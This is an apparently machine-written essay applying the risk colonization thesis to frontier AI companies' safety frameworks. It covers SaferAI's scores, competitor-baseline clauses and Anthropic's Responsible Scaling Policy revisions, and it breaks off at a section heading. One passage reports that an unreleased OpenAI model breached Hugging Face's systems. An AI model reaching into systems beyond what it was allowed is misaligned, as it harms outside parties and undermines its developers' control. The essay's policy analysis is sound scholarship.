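# Do AI Safety Frameworks Manage Public Risk or Institutional Risk? The Risk Colonization Thesis Applied to Frontier AI Companies

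## The risk colonization thesis and how it could apply to AI companies

According to the risk colonization thesis, organizations that protect the public from danger also face dangers of their own, such as blame, lawsuits and lost reputation, and managing those dangers changes how they protect the public. Rothstein, Huber and Gaskell (2006) developed the idea in *A theory of risk colonization* to explain why regulators had begun to describe so much of their work in terms of risk. All three had ties to the Centre for Analysis of Risk and Regulation (CARR) at the London School of Economics.

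The developers of the most capable AI models now do some of the work that regulators do in other industries. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework, a policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from their models. Critics and defenders disagree about whether these frameworks mainly manage the risk to the public or the risk to the companies. Rothstein, Huber and Gaskell's 2006 theory of risk colonization offers a way to examine that disagreement, but they wrote about public regulators. No published study appears to apply the theory by name to AI safety frameworks, so applying it here is an interpretation.

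### Societal risk and institutional risk

Rothstein and colleagues define societal risks as threats to members of society or their environment, and institutional risks as threats to the organization that manages a societal risk or to the legitimacy of its rules and methods. If infected beef reaches the shops, the danger to people's health is a societal risk, while the chance that an inquiry will blame the meat inspectors is an institutional risk. Reputational risk is the part of institutional risk that comes from how outsiders judge the organization.

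The distinction gave the three researchers a position in a debate of the time. The sociologist Ulrich Beck held that modern societies face new kinds of danger, while Frank Furedi, another sociologist, thought that scaremongers had created a climate of fear. Rothstein gave a different explanation when he restated the theory for general readers in CARR's magazine, *Risk&Regulation* (2006). He argued that regulators had come under growing pressure to account for how they handled threats, whether or not the threats themselves had grown.

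### How the mechanism works

Every regulator fails some of the time. Inspectors work with limited staff and uncertain science, several agencies share responsibility for the same problem, some firms disobey, and rules have unintended effects. For a long time, much of this failure stayed hidden. In a traditional British government department, officials followed opaque procedures, an elected minister answered for the result, and a general breakdown could involve so many bodies that it was hard to say which was to blame. Rothstein's example is the failure to enforce controls on BSE ("mad cow disease") in British slaughterhouses in the early 1990s.

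As governments handed regulation to independent agencies, they increased scrutiny through audits and reporting duties, partly to make up for the loss of direct democratic control. Agencies now had to record their failures and anticipate possible ones, and new categories of failure appeared. The number of known failures could therefore rise even if the public was no less safe. Each known failure gave critics a reason to doubt the agency, which is why Rothstein, in the CARR article, describes "better regulation" as itself a source of risk.

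An agency in this position can use the language of risk to explain why it did not prevent everything. If it had promised safety, any accident would break that promise, but if it had estimated the chance of an accident at one in a hundred thousand, it could reply that it had judged the chance acceptable. The US Environmental Protection Agency and the UK Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, both developed tools for assessing risk in the 1980s. Rothstein, in *Exploring national cultures of risk governance*, later called acceptable risk "a euphemistic boundary between an acceptable adverse outcome and an unacceptable failure".

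British flood policy illustrates the change. Officials moved from "flood defence", which suggests that engineers will keep the water out, to "flood risk management", and in doing so the government set explicit limits to its responsibilities. Similarly, when people released from prison committed violent offenses, probation officers began to defend their work as managing risk instead of securing public safety. The word "colonization" refers to this spread of risk management into more fields, including mental health care and child welfare, which few people had thought of as risk problems before.

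Calling a problem a risk does not always protect the agency. Estimates can be wrong, and an event that experts rated as very unlikely embarrasses them when it occurs. The public may also fear a rare disaster more than a stream of small accidents with the same total harm. Regulators then begin to manage their institutional risk directly. Some try persuasion and some blame others. The HSE developed a formal concept, "societal concerns", and used it to quantify and respond to public anxiety about matters it considered well managed but that could still hurt its reputation, such as children's activity centres. By this stage, the risk to the agency itself has begun to influence which public dangers receive attention.

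Rothstein and colleagues describe a spiral in which regulating a societal risk creates an institutional risk, and managing that institutional risk changes how regulators see societal risks. Regulators then take on new problems, which bring new ways to fail. Fear of blame can make responses to risk far out of proportion to the actual harm. British councils took down hanging flower baskets that had caused no accidents, and the rate of caesarean sections rose even though legal claims against the National Health Service had fallen. Rothstein mentions both cases in the CARR article as signs that officials may misjudge institutional risks, but he gives no data for either, so they only suggest how people may respond to blame.

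Under the risk colonization thesis, an agency's concern for its reputation can help or harm the public. An agency that expects a hostile audit may check its evidence more carefully, and Rothstein allows that managing institutional risk can improve the management of societal risk by making decisions more robust. But an agency may also protect itself at the public's expense, which is hard to see when "risk" refers to both the agency's exposure and the public's.

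### Power's secondary risk management

Michael Power, an accounting professor who also worked at CARR, had described a similar shift two years earlier. *The Risk Management of Everything* (Power, 2004), a lecture to chartered accountants, began with auditing. Auditors deal with a primary risk, that a company's financial statements contain a material error. Over time, audit firms also began to consider a secondary risk, that they would lose money and reputation if they missed the error. Power uses the term "secondary risk management" for experts and organizations managing their own exposure to blame alongside, or ahead of, the original danger. He saw it spreading to other professions, to insurers and to government.

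Power puts more weight on the damage than Rothstein and colleagues do. He argues that people who fear blame spend their time building records to show they followed procedure, and stop giving frank opinions. For example, university references for students became so bland that employers hired consultants to make their own checks. Each cautious referee acted sensibly, but together they made references less useful to everyone. Power thinks it matters little whether the procedures come from laws, voluntary codes or a firm's own rulebook, so his idea is easier to apply to AI companies than a theory of public regulators is. However, his evidence is mostly anecdotal, and he calls his survey of the accounting press impressionistic.

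His best example of a mismatch between reputational risk and actual harm is Shell's 1995 attempt to dispose of the Brent Spar, an old oil storage buoy, at sea. Shell had calculated that this would do the least damage to the environment. Protesters boycotted its filling stations, particularly in Germany, and the company lost money. If Shell's calculation was right, the pressure on its reputation pushed it toward a more harmful option.

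Power also raises an objection to his own distinction. For a firm whose main asset is its reputation, losing it is already a primary risk, and guarding against that loss is ordinary good management. The objection is relevant to AI companies because their customers have to take much about the product on trust. But it concerns only what is rational for the firm. A company can protect its reputation well and still leave the public exposed if the events that hurt its reputation differ from those that do the most harm.

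Outside rankings give organizations more reason to protect their reputations. *Reputational risk as a logic of organizing in late modernity* (Power, Scheytt and colleagues, 2009) argues that English universities changed their practices in response to the bodies that evaluate and rank them. AI companies now face assessments too, including *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025).

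### Where the theory applies less well

Rothstein calls the theory an idealized model. It describes tightly controlled regulators who must record, anticipate and explain every gap. In practice, scrutiny is less consistent, and he expected risk ideas to take hold more in some fields than in others.

Risk-based approaches also took hold in some countries more than in others. Rothstein, Borraz and Huber (2013), in *Risk and the limits of governance*, found that they had "colonised" governance in the UK but were applied much less in France and Germany. They traced the difference to each country's norms and accountability structures, which affect how officials identify bad outcomes and whether they can openly accept them. French citizens expect the state to provide security, and the constitution guarantees equality. Rothstein recounts that during the 2009 swine flu pandemic, the French health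 minister chose to vaccinate everyone. Vaccinating a third of the population would have achieved herd immunity, but she had no legal grounds for deciding which third. German law gives the state a duty to protect people from danger and treats danger as either present or absent, which leaves courts little room to weigh degrees of risk against cost. On workplace safety, Demeritt, Paul and colleagues contrast the UK, which explicitly permits such trade-offs, with other European countries that mandate ambitious safety goals.

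French and German officials still had to deal with failure. France set up early-warning systems and crisis units in its ministries, and Germany moved the hardest trade-offs into expert bodies and negotiations with interest groups. Britain, France and Germany therefore all seem to face institutional risk, and the language of acceptable risk is one response that suited British forms of accountability.

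Scrutiny is the important condition for AI companies, because risk colonization does not start without it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), outside assessments of whether developers comply with their frameworks remain limited, and no standardized external audits exist. A company has little institutional risk to manage from failures that nobody can detect. The unnoticed lapses in British slaughterhouses may therefore be a closer parallel than the HSE's anxiety about its image.

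### From regulators to companies that write their own rules

The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) counted at least 12 companies that had published or announced safety frameworks by November 2025. Most frameworks contain capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability at which the company calls for stronger safeguards or further review. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) matches these thresholds to planned safeguards and requires Risk Reports, which are periodic public assessments of the overall risk from the company's models. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three capability areas that could lead to severe harm, including biology and chemistry. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines Critical Capability Levels for severe risks and lower Tracked Capability Levels for significant ones.

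An AI company creates the danger that its framework addresses and earns money by releasing the model, whereas a meat inspector does not raise the cattle. The 2006 theory does not account for this profit motive. The company also has direct power over the danger, since it can decline to build or release a model. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported a recent use of that power, on November 30, 2026.

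The company also writes the rules by which others judge it. Anthropic calls its policy a "voluntary framework" and says it will keep updating it. Google DeepMind decides for itself whether the risk remaining after safeguards is acceptable, and acknowledges that its assessments often involve subjective analysis. This flexibility is defensible because the science is young and a rigid rule might soon be wrong. But a company that can rewrite a rule can also avoid recording a failure under it, which is much harder for an agency that answers to a legislature and an outside auditor.

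People outside the company would bear most of the harm. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, found a gap between those vulnerable to AI risks and those responsible for preventing them. For most risks, the experts placed primary responsibility on the developers of general-purpose AI and on governments, regulators and standards bodies. Aviation and medicine have the same gap, but mandatory standards, enforcement and liability help to close it. The paper describes comparable mechanisms for AI as "nascent or absent".

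### An invented example

The following illustration does not come from Rothstein or Power. Let *p* be the probability of an event and *H* the harm it would do to the public, so the expected public loss is *p* × *H*. Let *a* be the probability that the company gets blamed if the event happens, and *C* the loss that blame would cause the company. The company's expected loss is then *p* × *a* × *C*.

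Suppose that Threat 1 is a terrorist attack using a pathogen made with a model's help. It is unlikely but would be terrible, and investigators might never trace it to one company's model. Threat 2 is a scandal over a chatbot's behavior. It is far more likely, does limited harm and clearly involves the company. All losses are in the same unit.

| | *p* | *H* | *a* | *C* | Expected public loss | Expected company loss |
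|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat 1: pathogen attack | 1% | 1,000 | 0.2 | 100 | 10 | 0.2 |
| Threat 2: chatbot scandal | 20% | 5 | 1 | 20 | 1 | 4 |

The pathogen attack is ten times as serious as the scandal for the public, but only one-twentieth as serious for the company. If both threats were equally easy to reduce, a manager who cared only about the company's expected loss would start with the scandal.

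The reversal comes from the ratio *a* × *C* / *H*, the company's expected loss per unit of public harm once an event has happened. *p* does not cause it, because *p* appears in both formulas. The ratio is 0.02 for the attack and 4 for the scandal. If it were the same for every threat, even a wholly selfish company would rank dangers as the public does. Better investigation of incidents would raise *a*, but even if blame were certain, the company's expected loss from the attack would rise only to 1, still below the scandal's 4. For the two to match, *C* would also have to rise to 400. *C* cannot exceed what the company has to lose, although *H* can. If the company were worth 300, the attack could never become its larger expected loss, however harshly courts and customers treated it.

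With other numbers, the two rankings would agree, and the people who run a company may care about *H* for its own sake. The formulas are more useful for showing what a framework can change. Safeguards that make an attack less likely reduce *p*, which benefits both the public and the company. A published procedure might reduce only *a* or *C*, because the company can show after a disaster that it followed its policy. That would not make the public safer. Publication can also raise *a*, because outsiders can hold the company to its promises.

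### Three tests

One way to tell these effects apart is to look at what the frameworks measure. To manage societal risk, a company needs to estimate the likelihood and severity of harm, and ideally to set a risk tolerance, which is a stated limit on how much risk is acceptable. A capability threshold describes what a model can do, which is only part of that estimate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that frameworks typically lack the explicit quantitative risk thresholds used in aviation or nuclear power. Either immature science or corporate self-protection could explain this, so it matters what companies measure instead and whether those measures track harm to the public.

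A company's conduct is stronger evidence of which risk it manages when a competitor's release or lost revenue makes a commitment hard to keep. Until then, keeping the commitment serves both the public and the company's image. Under that pressure, a company that manages public risk should keep the safeguard or replace it with something equally protective, while one that manages its own exposure can soften the promise or keep it only where outsiders are watching. Anthropic's first policy, for example, contained a pause commitment, a promise to stop development and deployment if adequate safeguards were not ready. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the company's substantial revision of the policy in February 2026. A company might also keep a promise under pressure only because breaking it would look worse, in which case concern for reputation would have protected the public.

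It also matters who judges compliance. A company that grades itself controls both the standard and the record of its failures. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in its forthcoming model Astra, based on its own evaluations and expert assessments. The announcement was candid, but outsiders learned of the problem because OpenAI chose to tell them. An independent reviewer with access to the evidence could report problems that a company would prefer not to disclose. But Power observed that auditors who feared liability preferred to give opinions on a company's procedures and hesitated to say whether its controls worked. Government AI safety institutes, which test advanced models but usually cannot regulate them, could also act as outside judges, but they too have reputations to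 protect.

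## The case that company safety frameworks protect the company first

A company that wanted a safety framework mainly for its own protection would promise to follow procedures without saying how much risk was too much, and would keep the right to change its promises later. Critics can point to both features in published frameworks. Their case is strongest where companies left out commitments that would have added little burden but exposed them to more blame.

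### How 12 frameworks scored

The most detailed evidence comes from SaferAI, a research organization. Its paper *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* compares 12 frameworks with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, using 65 weighted criteria in four dimensions that count equally. The dimensions are risk identification (finding dangers), risk analysis and evaluation (setting limits and measuring against them), risk treatment (safeguards), and risk governance (who makes decisions and who checks them).

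On each criterion, a company scored 0% if it did not mention the practice, 50% if it described the practice with important gaps, and 100% if its commitment was exemplary. Four other scores were possible between these. A promise that "we will" do something scored higher than a statement that "we may consider" it. Two researchers did the initial scoring, and two others reviewed every score. The researchers scored only the framework, so a company got no credit for good practice it described elsewhere.

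| Company | Total | Governance | Treatment | Analysis and evaluation | Identification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 23% | 16% | 11% |
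| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% |

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since replaced the versions that SaferAI scored. SaferAI had also helped write the framework of G42, which came third. SaferAI's standard was deliberately demanding, but a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median of 18%.

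Of the 12 companies, Meta scored highest on defining its risk tolerance, with 22%, followed by OpenAI with 16%. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or seriously injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars, but it does not state what probability of such harm it would accept. None of the companies documented a process for choosing its tolerance.

Scores for unknown risks were even lower. Nine companies scored 0% on commitments to look for kinds of danger they had not already listed, and the other three scored at most 10%. OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, promised a dedicated workstream to identify new categories of risk, but SaferAI found no such commitment in the later version. On the risk colonization thesis, a company has a reason to avoid this kind of search, because once it finds a danger, it can no longer claim that the danger was unforeseen.

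### Why an undefined tolerance can protect a company

A published risk figure protects an organization only if others accept its right to choose that figure. Published estimates helped Rothstein's British regulators defend themselves after accidents, but those regulators worked under laws that allowed them to weigh risk against cost. An AI company that sets its own limit has only its own authority. Suppose a company promised to accept no more than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that its model would contribute to an attack that killed 1,000 people. Critics could ask who had agreed to that figure. If an attack happened, investigators would ask for the company's own estimate. An estimate of 1 in 1,000 would show that the company had broken its rule, and if it had no estimate, it could not show that it had ever checked. A company that had promised only to keep risk "acceptable" could still argue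 about what the word meant.

SaferAI acknowledges that detailed commitments may expose a company to liability, but argues that frameworks are meant to create that accountability. An explicit risk tolerance would also let outsiders see when a company relaxed its standards.

Vagueness is a disadvantage for the company too, because it cannot prove that it met a limit it never set. It can still show that it followed its procedures. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic promised outside reviews about once a year but restricted them to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The auditors Power described also preferred to judge procedures rather than whether controls worked.

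### Safeguards that depend on competitors

Marginal risk is the risk that a model adds compared with a baseline, such as a world without the model. Measuring it is often sensible and usually easier than estimating total risk. However, *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the 13 organizations with frameworks also used, or appeared to use, competitors' models as a baseline. The policy brief, written for the research organization GovAI, points out that an airline could hardly ask to relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers.

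In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI says that it could adjust its safeguards if another developer released a model without comparable protection at High or Critical capability, the two levels that trigger safeguards. It would first have to confirm this rigorously. It would also have to judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly and keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew immediate criticism. OpenAI also considers the "baseline risk from other deployments" in its ordinary decisions about whether safeguards are sufficient, without attaching the same conditions. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August 2026 that the company was rewriting the framework.

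Google DeepMind's clause, in the April 2026 version of its framework, has fewer conditions. When deciding whether a model that could be misused is safe enough to release, the company may consider what other public models can do and how well their developers protect them. If those models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, it reasons, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". It may also accept security measures at least as strong as those protecting comparable models. The clause does not require the company to announce that it relied on such a comparison or to stay ahead of the competitor.

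Researchers disagree about when Google DeepMind introduced the idea. Williams and colleagues trace it to version 2.0, in which the company said its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. SaferAI dates it to version 3.0, which let the company use comparisons with competitors to justify releasing a model.

A public-interest argument for these clauses is that strict safeguards on one model may prevent very little harm if a terrorist can get the same help from a competitor's unprotected model. Google DeepMind similarly says that some of its measures would protect society effectively only if all relevant organizations provided similar protection.

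The argument is weaker for harms that grow with the number of users, such as damage to people's mental health. Suppose three companies each sell a model that causes an expected 1 unit of harm per year. Company A, the market leader, weakens its safeguards and its expected harm rises to 5, which takes the total from 3 to 7. Companies B and C then use the comparison with A to justify relaxing their own safeguards until each causes 4 units. The total is now 13, but B and C can still truthfully say that they are safer than A, which helps them defend themselves if one of their models causes an accident.

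OpenAI's rule against meaningfully increasing overall risk would forbid B's decision if OpenAI could measure the increase. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can do this reliably. Companies find it difficult to test even their own models, and they would have to assess a competitor's model from outside, perhaps without knowing about the competitor's confidential safeguards. Two models with different strengths could also be more dangerous together than either is alone.

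Small increases in risk can also compound. If every company dismissed a 5% increase over the current baseline as too small to matter, ten successive increases would raise the risk by 63%. No single decision would look reckless, and it would be hard to say which company was to blame.

### Whether companies keep their promises

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks. SaferAI counted 12 that had done so and six that had not, including Mistral AI and Inflection AI. But the promise is easy to keep if a company can later change its framework.

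xAI offers the clearest example, though it is outside the three companies at the center of this debate. Its draft framework included specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 it released Grok 4, whose results on cyber tests exceeded the thresholds in the draft, and in August it published a final framework without them. It also released Grok 4 without a model card, a public report on a model's testing and limits, despite having committed to share its evaluation results.

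Google DeepMind made some of its commitments less precise in 2025. Version 2.0 of its framework gave a doubling of the pace of AI research as an example of a dangerous acceleration, but version 3.0 referred only to "substantially accelerating from historical rates". The company also removed the names of the councils that oversaw the process. SaferAI found no clear justification for these changes, though it cautioned that a company can simplify a public document while improving what it does internally. According to an outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the next version raised the security standard for misuse risks and added lower capability levels that trigger action earlier, but still relied on internal judgment with "limited external accountability".

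What a safety framework promises can depend on the company's own definitions. When OpenAI updated its framework in 2025, it said it would continue to publish its findings "with each frontier model release". The framework promises this information "for major deployments". OpenAI decides which models are at the frontier and which deployments are major, so a missing report does not necessarily break either promise.

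OpenAI also wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. The rewrite was still in progress in August 2026, although Astra might already have reached that level in cybersecurity, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. OpenAI had stated an expectation, not a commitment, but the rules for its most dangerous models were unfinished when it needed them.

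Other changes are harder for outsiders to assess. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI says the team still exists.

Rankings also depend on what the researchers count. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, rates Google DeepMind above Meta in its AI Safety Index, which uses 33 indicators in six domains. SaferAI puts Meta one percentage point ahead. It says it scores only written commitments, whereas other assessments include safety research and model cards. A low score from SaferAI is therefore good evidence that a company has avoided binding itself, and weaker evidence that its models are unsafe.

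### How companies write about responsibility

Companies' other publications show a similar reluctance to say who would answer for a disaster. In *What is Safety?*, De, Lima and Zou (2026) coded 75 documents from the websites of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for what the companies discussed and how they presented it. They searched each site for words such as "harm", "trust" and "accountability", and kept the relevant documents from the top results. The collection, completed in July 2025, contained 38 updates, 28 opinion or perspective pieces, and 9 help or research documents.

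De and colleagues found that companies described safety as a responsibility shared with governments, users and civil society, but left it unclear who would face consequences if a model hurt someone. Google urged governments to be cautious about changing liability law because the wrong rules "might place unfair blame", among other harms. Anthropic wanted regulation to be "as surgical as possible". OpenAI stressed that it could not predict every use or abuse of its technology. De and colleagues argue that such statements leave room for failure, much as the language of acceptable risk did for the regulators Rothstein described.

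The companies also compared AI safety with safety in nuclear power and aviation. Those industries have outside inspectors and numerical risk limits, so the comparison gives AI companies some credibility that their own frameworks do not yet justify.

This study is interpretive and starts from a critical view of corporate power. Some of its material also counts against that view. Anthropic called for independent checks, and Google wrote that leaving companies to set standards on their own for some contentious uses of AI would be "undemocratic". A statement about shared responsibility can also be true, since a model's effects depend partly on its users.

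A developer can test a model in its own laboratory much more easily than it can observe what happens when a hospital or school uses it. If it treats safety mainly as a property of the model, its own engineers become the main experts and harms that arise in use receive less attention. Its risk management can then become very thorough while moving away from the harm it was supposed to prevent. SaferAI's results fit this concern, since ten of the 12 companies scored 10% or less on monitoring changes outside the model, such as attackers becoming more capable.

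### Other explanations for weak frameworks

Readers cannot tell from a framework's weakness alone why a company made it weak. The company might fear blame, but it might also want flexibility so that it doesn't lose customers to a faster competitor, or it might leave its limits vague because nobody knows how to measure the risk.

The missing numbers fit all three explanations. Even a company that copied every best practice would have scored only 39% on risk analysis and evaluation, and SaferAI suggests that the necessary methods may not exist yet. Immature science is a weaker excuse for companies' near-zero scores on explaining how they chose their risk tolerance and on asking outsiders what risk they would accept, because neither requires precise measurement.

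Critics have better evidence on governance. Banks and nuclear operators have long used risk committees and internal audits, and an AI company that copied its peers' best governance practices would have scored 75%. The median score was 20%, and seven companies, including OpenAI, scored 0% on internal audit. Immature science cannot explain this gap, but competition might, because an independent reviewer could delay a profitable release.

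Measures that are easy to adopt but expose a company to criticism are a more useful test of whether it protects itself first. One is a promise to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference. All 12 companies scored 0% on it. The promise would require no scientific breakthrough and need not delay a release, but it would stop a company from suppressing bad news. Fear of blame explains this finding better than it explains the others. But companies may want to keep dangerous technical details or trade secrets out of the reports, and the lack of a promise does not show that any company has interfered with a report.

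Some commitments are difficult to explain as blame avoidance. OpenAI promises to announce any reduction in safeguards under its competitor clause, which would invite criticism. Anthropic's 2025 policy let staff report violations anonymously and ruled out contract terms that would discourage them from raising safety concerns in public. SaferAI scored these protections at 90%. The competitor clauses look more like a response to competition, since safeguards take time and money, although Williams and colleagues note that no company states this reason.

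The frameworks' choice of dangers is also hard for the critics to explain. A company concerned only with its reputation would worry more about a likely chatbot scandal than about a rare pathogen attack, but the frameworks concentrate on threats like the attack. In 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks that its framework tracks, saying that it did not meet the definition of severe harm, and left political manipulation to its other policies. Critics cited by De and colleagues reply that talk of future catastrophes draws attention away from harms that companies are already causing, so the same choice of dangers can support either side.

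OpenAI's conduct in 2026 is harder to explain by competition alone. Axios reported that the company had paused two weeks of reinforcement learning, a form of training based on rewards, and was keeping its largest planned run on hold. OpenAI later said it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened safeguards. These delays were costly, but they came after another unreleased OpenAI model had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and outside scrutiny had increased. OpenAI said its new measures were not simply a reaction to the breach. Concern for the public and fear of another scandal would each have given the company reason to slow down.

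## The case that reputational stakes make companies reduce public risk

Defenders of safety frameworks can accept that companies fear embarrassment and argue that this fear makes the frameworks work. Even when no law requires a safeguard, a company that has publicly promised one has a reason to add it, because staff, customers and journalists may notice if it doesn't. On this view, institutional risk gives outsiders a way to make companies protect the public.

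In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes how reputational pressure can spread from one company to another. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. Once a few have done this, he writes, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. He calls the process a "Race to the Top". His evidence is his own experience of recruiting, and he refers to the practice only as "X", so outsiders cannot easily check the claim.

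Reputation can enforce a promise only up to a certain cost. Suppose a safeguard costs a company $10 million, and breaking its promise to install it would cost $40 million in lost trust if outsiders noticed. If they have a 50% chance of noticing, breaking the promise has an expected cost of $20 million, so even a selfish company installs the safeguard. But if the next safeguard costs $100 million, the company would do better to break its promise, even if outsiders were certain to notice. It may also have less expensive options. It could openly change the promise, at a cost of perhaps $15 million, or decide that its model had not yet reached the level at which the promise applied, which might cost nothing unless someone checked.

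Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a good test of the argument because the company has revised it eight times since 2023 and published a record of the changes.

### What the original policy achieved

The first version, from September 2023, relied on if-then commitments. If a model crossed a capability threshold, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic would have to apply a stricter set of safeguards, which it called an AI Safety Level (ASL). If the safeguards were not ready in time, the pause commitment applied.

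Anthropic (2026) believes earlier versions of the policy worked as the "internal forcing function" it had hoped for, making staff treat safeguards as requirements for launching a model, according to its announcement of version 3.0. The ASL-3 standard mainly concerns people with modest resources who want chemical or biological weapons. To meet it, Anthropic developed classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous content. It activated the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025.

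Anthropic also says it applied safeguards when it was unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold. A company that cared only about avoiding costs would have used that uncertainty to justify waiting. However, Anthropic describes the cost of ASL-3 as reasonable, so this example shows only that a promise can work when it is affordable to keep. Outsiders also have only the company's word that it would have done less without the policy.

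Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard in May 2025, the same month it activated the safeguards. The earlier wording had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the attackers the company needed to stop. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the revision excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state. Anthropic reasoned that dangerous users were more likely to bypass a model's safeguards with a jailbreak than to steal the model. That may be right, but the timing shows that a company can make a commitment easier to meet just as it takes effect.

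The third achievement Anthropic reports is that other companies followed its example. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months, and some companies added classifiers for biological weapons content. GovAI counts 11 other companies with frameworks. The low scores SaferAI gave suggest that many of them copied the format more closely than the commitments.

### Version 3.0 and the end of the pause commitment

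On February 24, 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the pause commitment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer stopped to build safeguards while others continued without them, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet but wanted to prepare for it.

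The new policy separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the industry. Anthropic promises to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 against chemical and biological misuse, whatever its competitors do. But it only recommends security strong enough to stop well-resourced states from stealing a model, and says it cannot commit to following its recommendations on its own. Anthropic has thus set explicit limits on its responsibility, as British officials did when they moved from "flood defence" to "flood risk management".

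Anthropic still makes some promises to delay, but they depend on its competitors. If it has built or is about to build a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that nobody else will soon, it promises to delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It can stop waiting once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, it promises to match their safeguards, and to delay if necessary.

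Two new kinds of document are supposed to keep pressure on Anthropic. The Frontier Safety Roadmap lists public goals that the company will grade itself on but does not treat as binding. Anthropic also publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, in which it has to explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. The reports also cover some models that it uses only internally. If the company decides to proceed largely because competitors' models are also dangerous, the report must be approved by its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board.

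### Whether dropping the promise made the public less safe

GovAI's reviewers argue that Anthropic's pause commitment had raised the reputational stakes of releasing a model without adequate safeguards. Breaking the commitment would have brought public scrutiny and possibly regulatory action, while pausing would have shown that the company took the danger seriously. The reviewers do not expect the same reaction to a Risk Report that admits an unacceptable risk but justifies the release.

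But the old promise was weaker than it looked. The first version of the policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency" involving a reckless competitor. The second version broadened the exception so it could apply if another developer was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have had to press the US government to act. The exception was in a footnote, and GovAI's reviewers already thought the company was unlikely to pause.

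Critics accused Anthropic of letting people believe that the commitment was binding, and GovAI's reviewers agree that it failed to correct that impression. Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of version 3.0, describes its biggest change as a move away from "implied unilateral commitments". Those who think Anthropic broke a promise can object to the word "implied", because the company had called its policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards. They can also object that a promise has little value if the company can withdraw it before it becomes hard to keep. Losing trust harmed Anthropic, as the reputational argument predicts, but not enough to stop the change.

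Anthropic also argues that the old policy rewarded the wrong behavior. As GovAI reports it, crossing a higher threshold would have required very costly safeguards or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare that it had crossed one. This is a clear case of institutional risk distorting the measurement of societal risk. If a bad test result might force the company to stop work, its staff have a reason to demand stronger evidence before accepting that result, and they can do so without lying.

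The problem is worst when the evidence is ambiguous, as it was for biological weapons. Anthropic says its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. The company supported an extensive laboratory trial, but the results were still unclear, partly because more powerful models exist by the time such long studies finish. Because either conclusion was defensible, a manager who wanted to avoid a pause could have argued that the risk was low.

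Removing the penalty for crossing a threshold makes it easier to report the crossing honestly, but it also weakens the pressure that helped produce the ASL-3 safeguards. A company that wanted both benefits could attach penalties to poor preparation or incomplete reporting instead of to the test result. GovAI's reviewers suggest steps in this direction, such as minimum staffing for safety goals and board approval before the release of very capable models. They describe these as a relatively small burden, so the collective action problem does not explain why Anthropic left them out.

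On balance, the reviewers preferred that Anthropic openly weaken its commitments rather than make a promise it would not keep. They worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything like Risk Reports. They also pointed out that if only collective action can solve the problem, Anthropic should push harder for regulation.

### How Anthropic changed the policy after February

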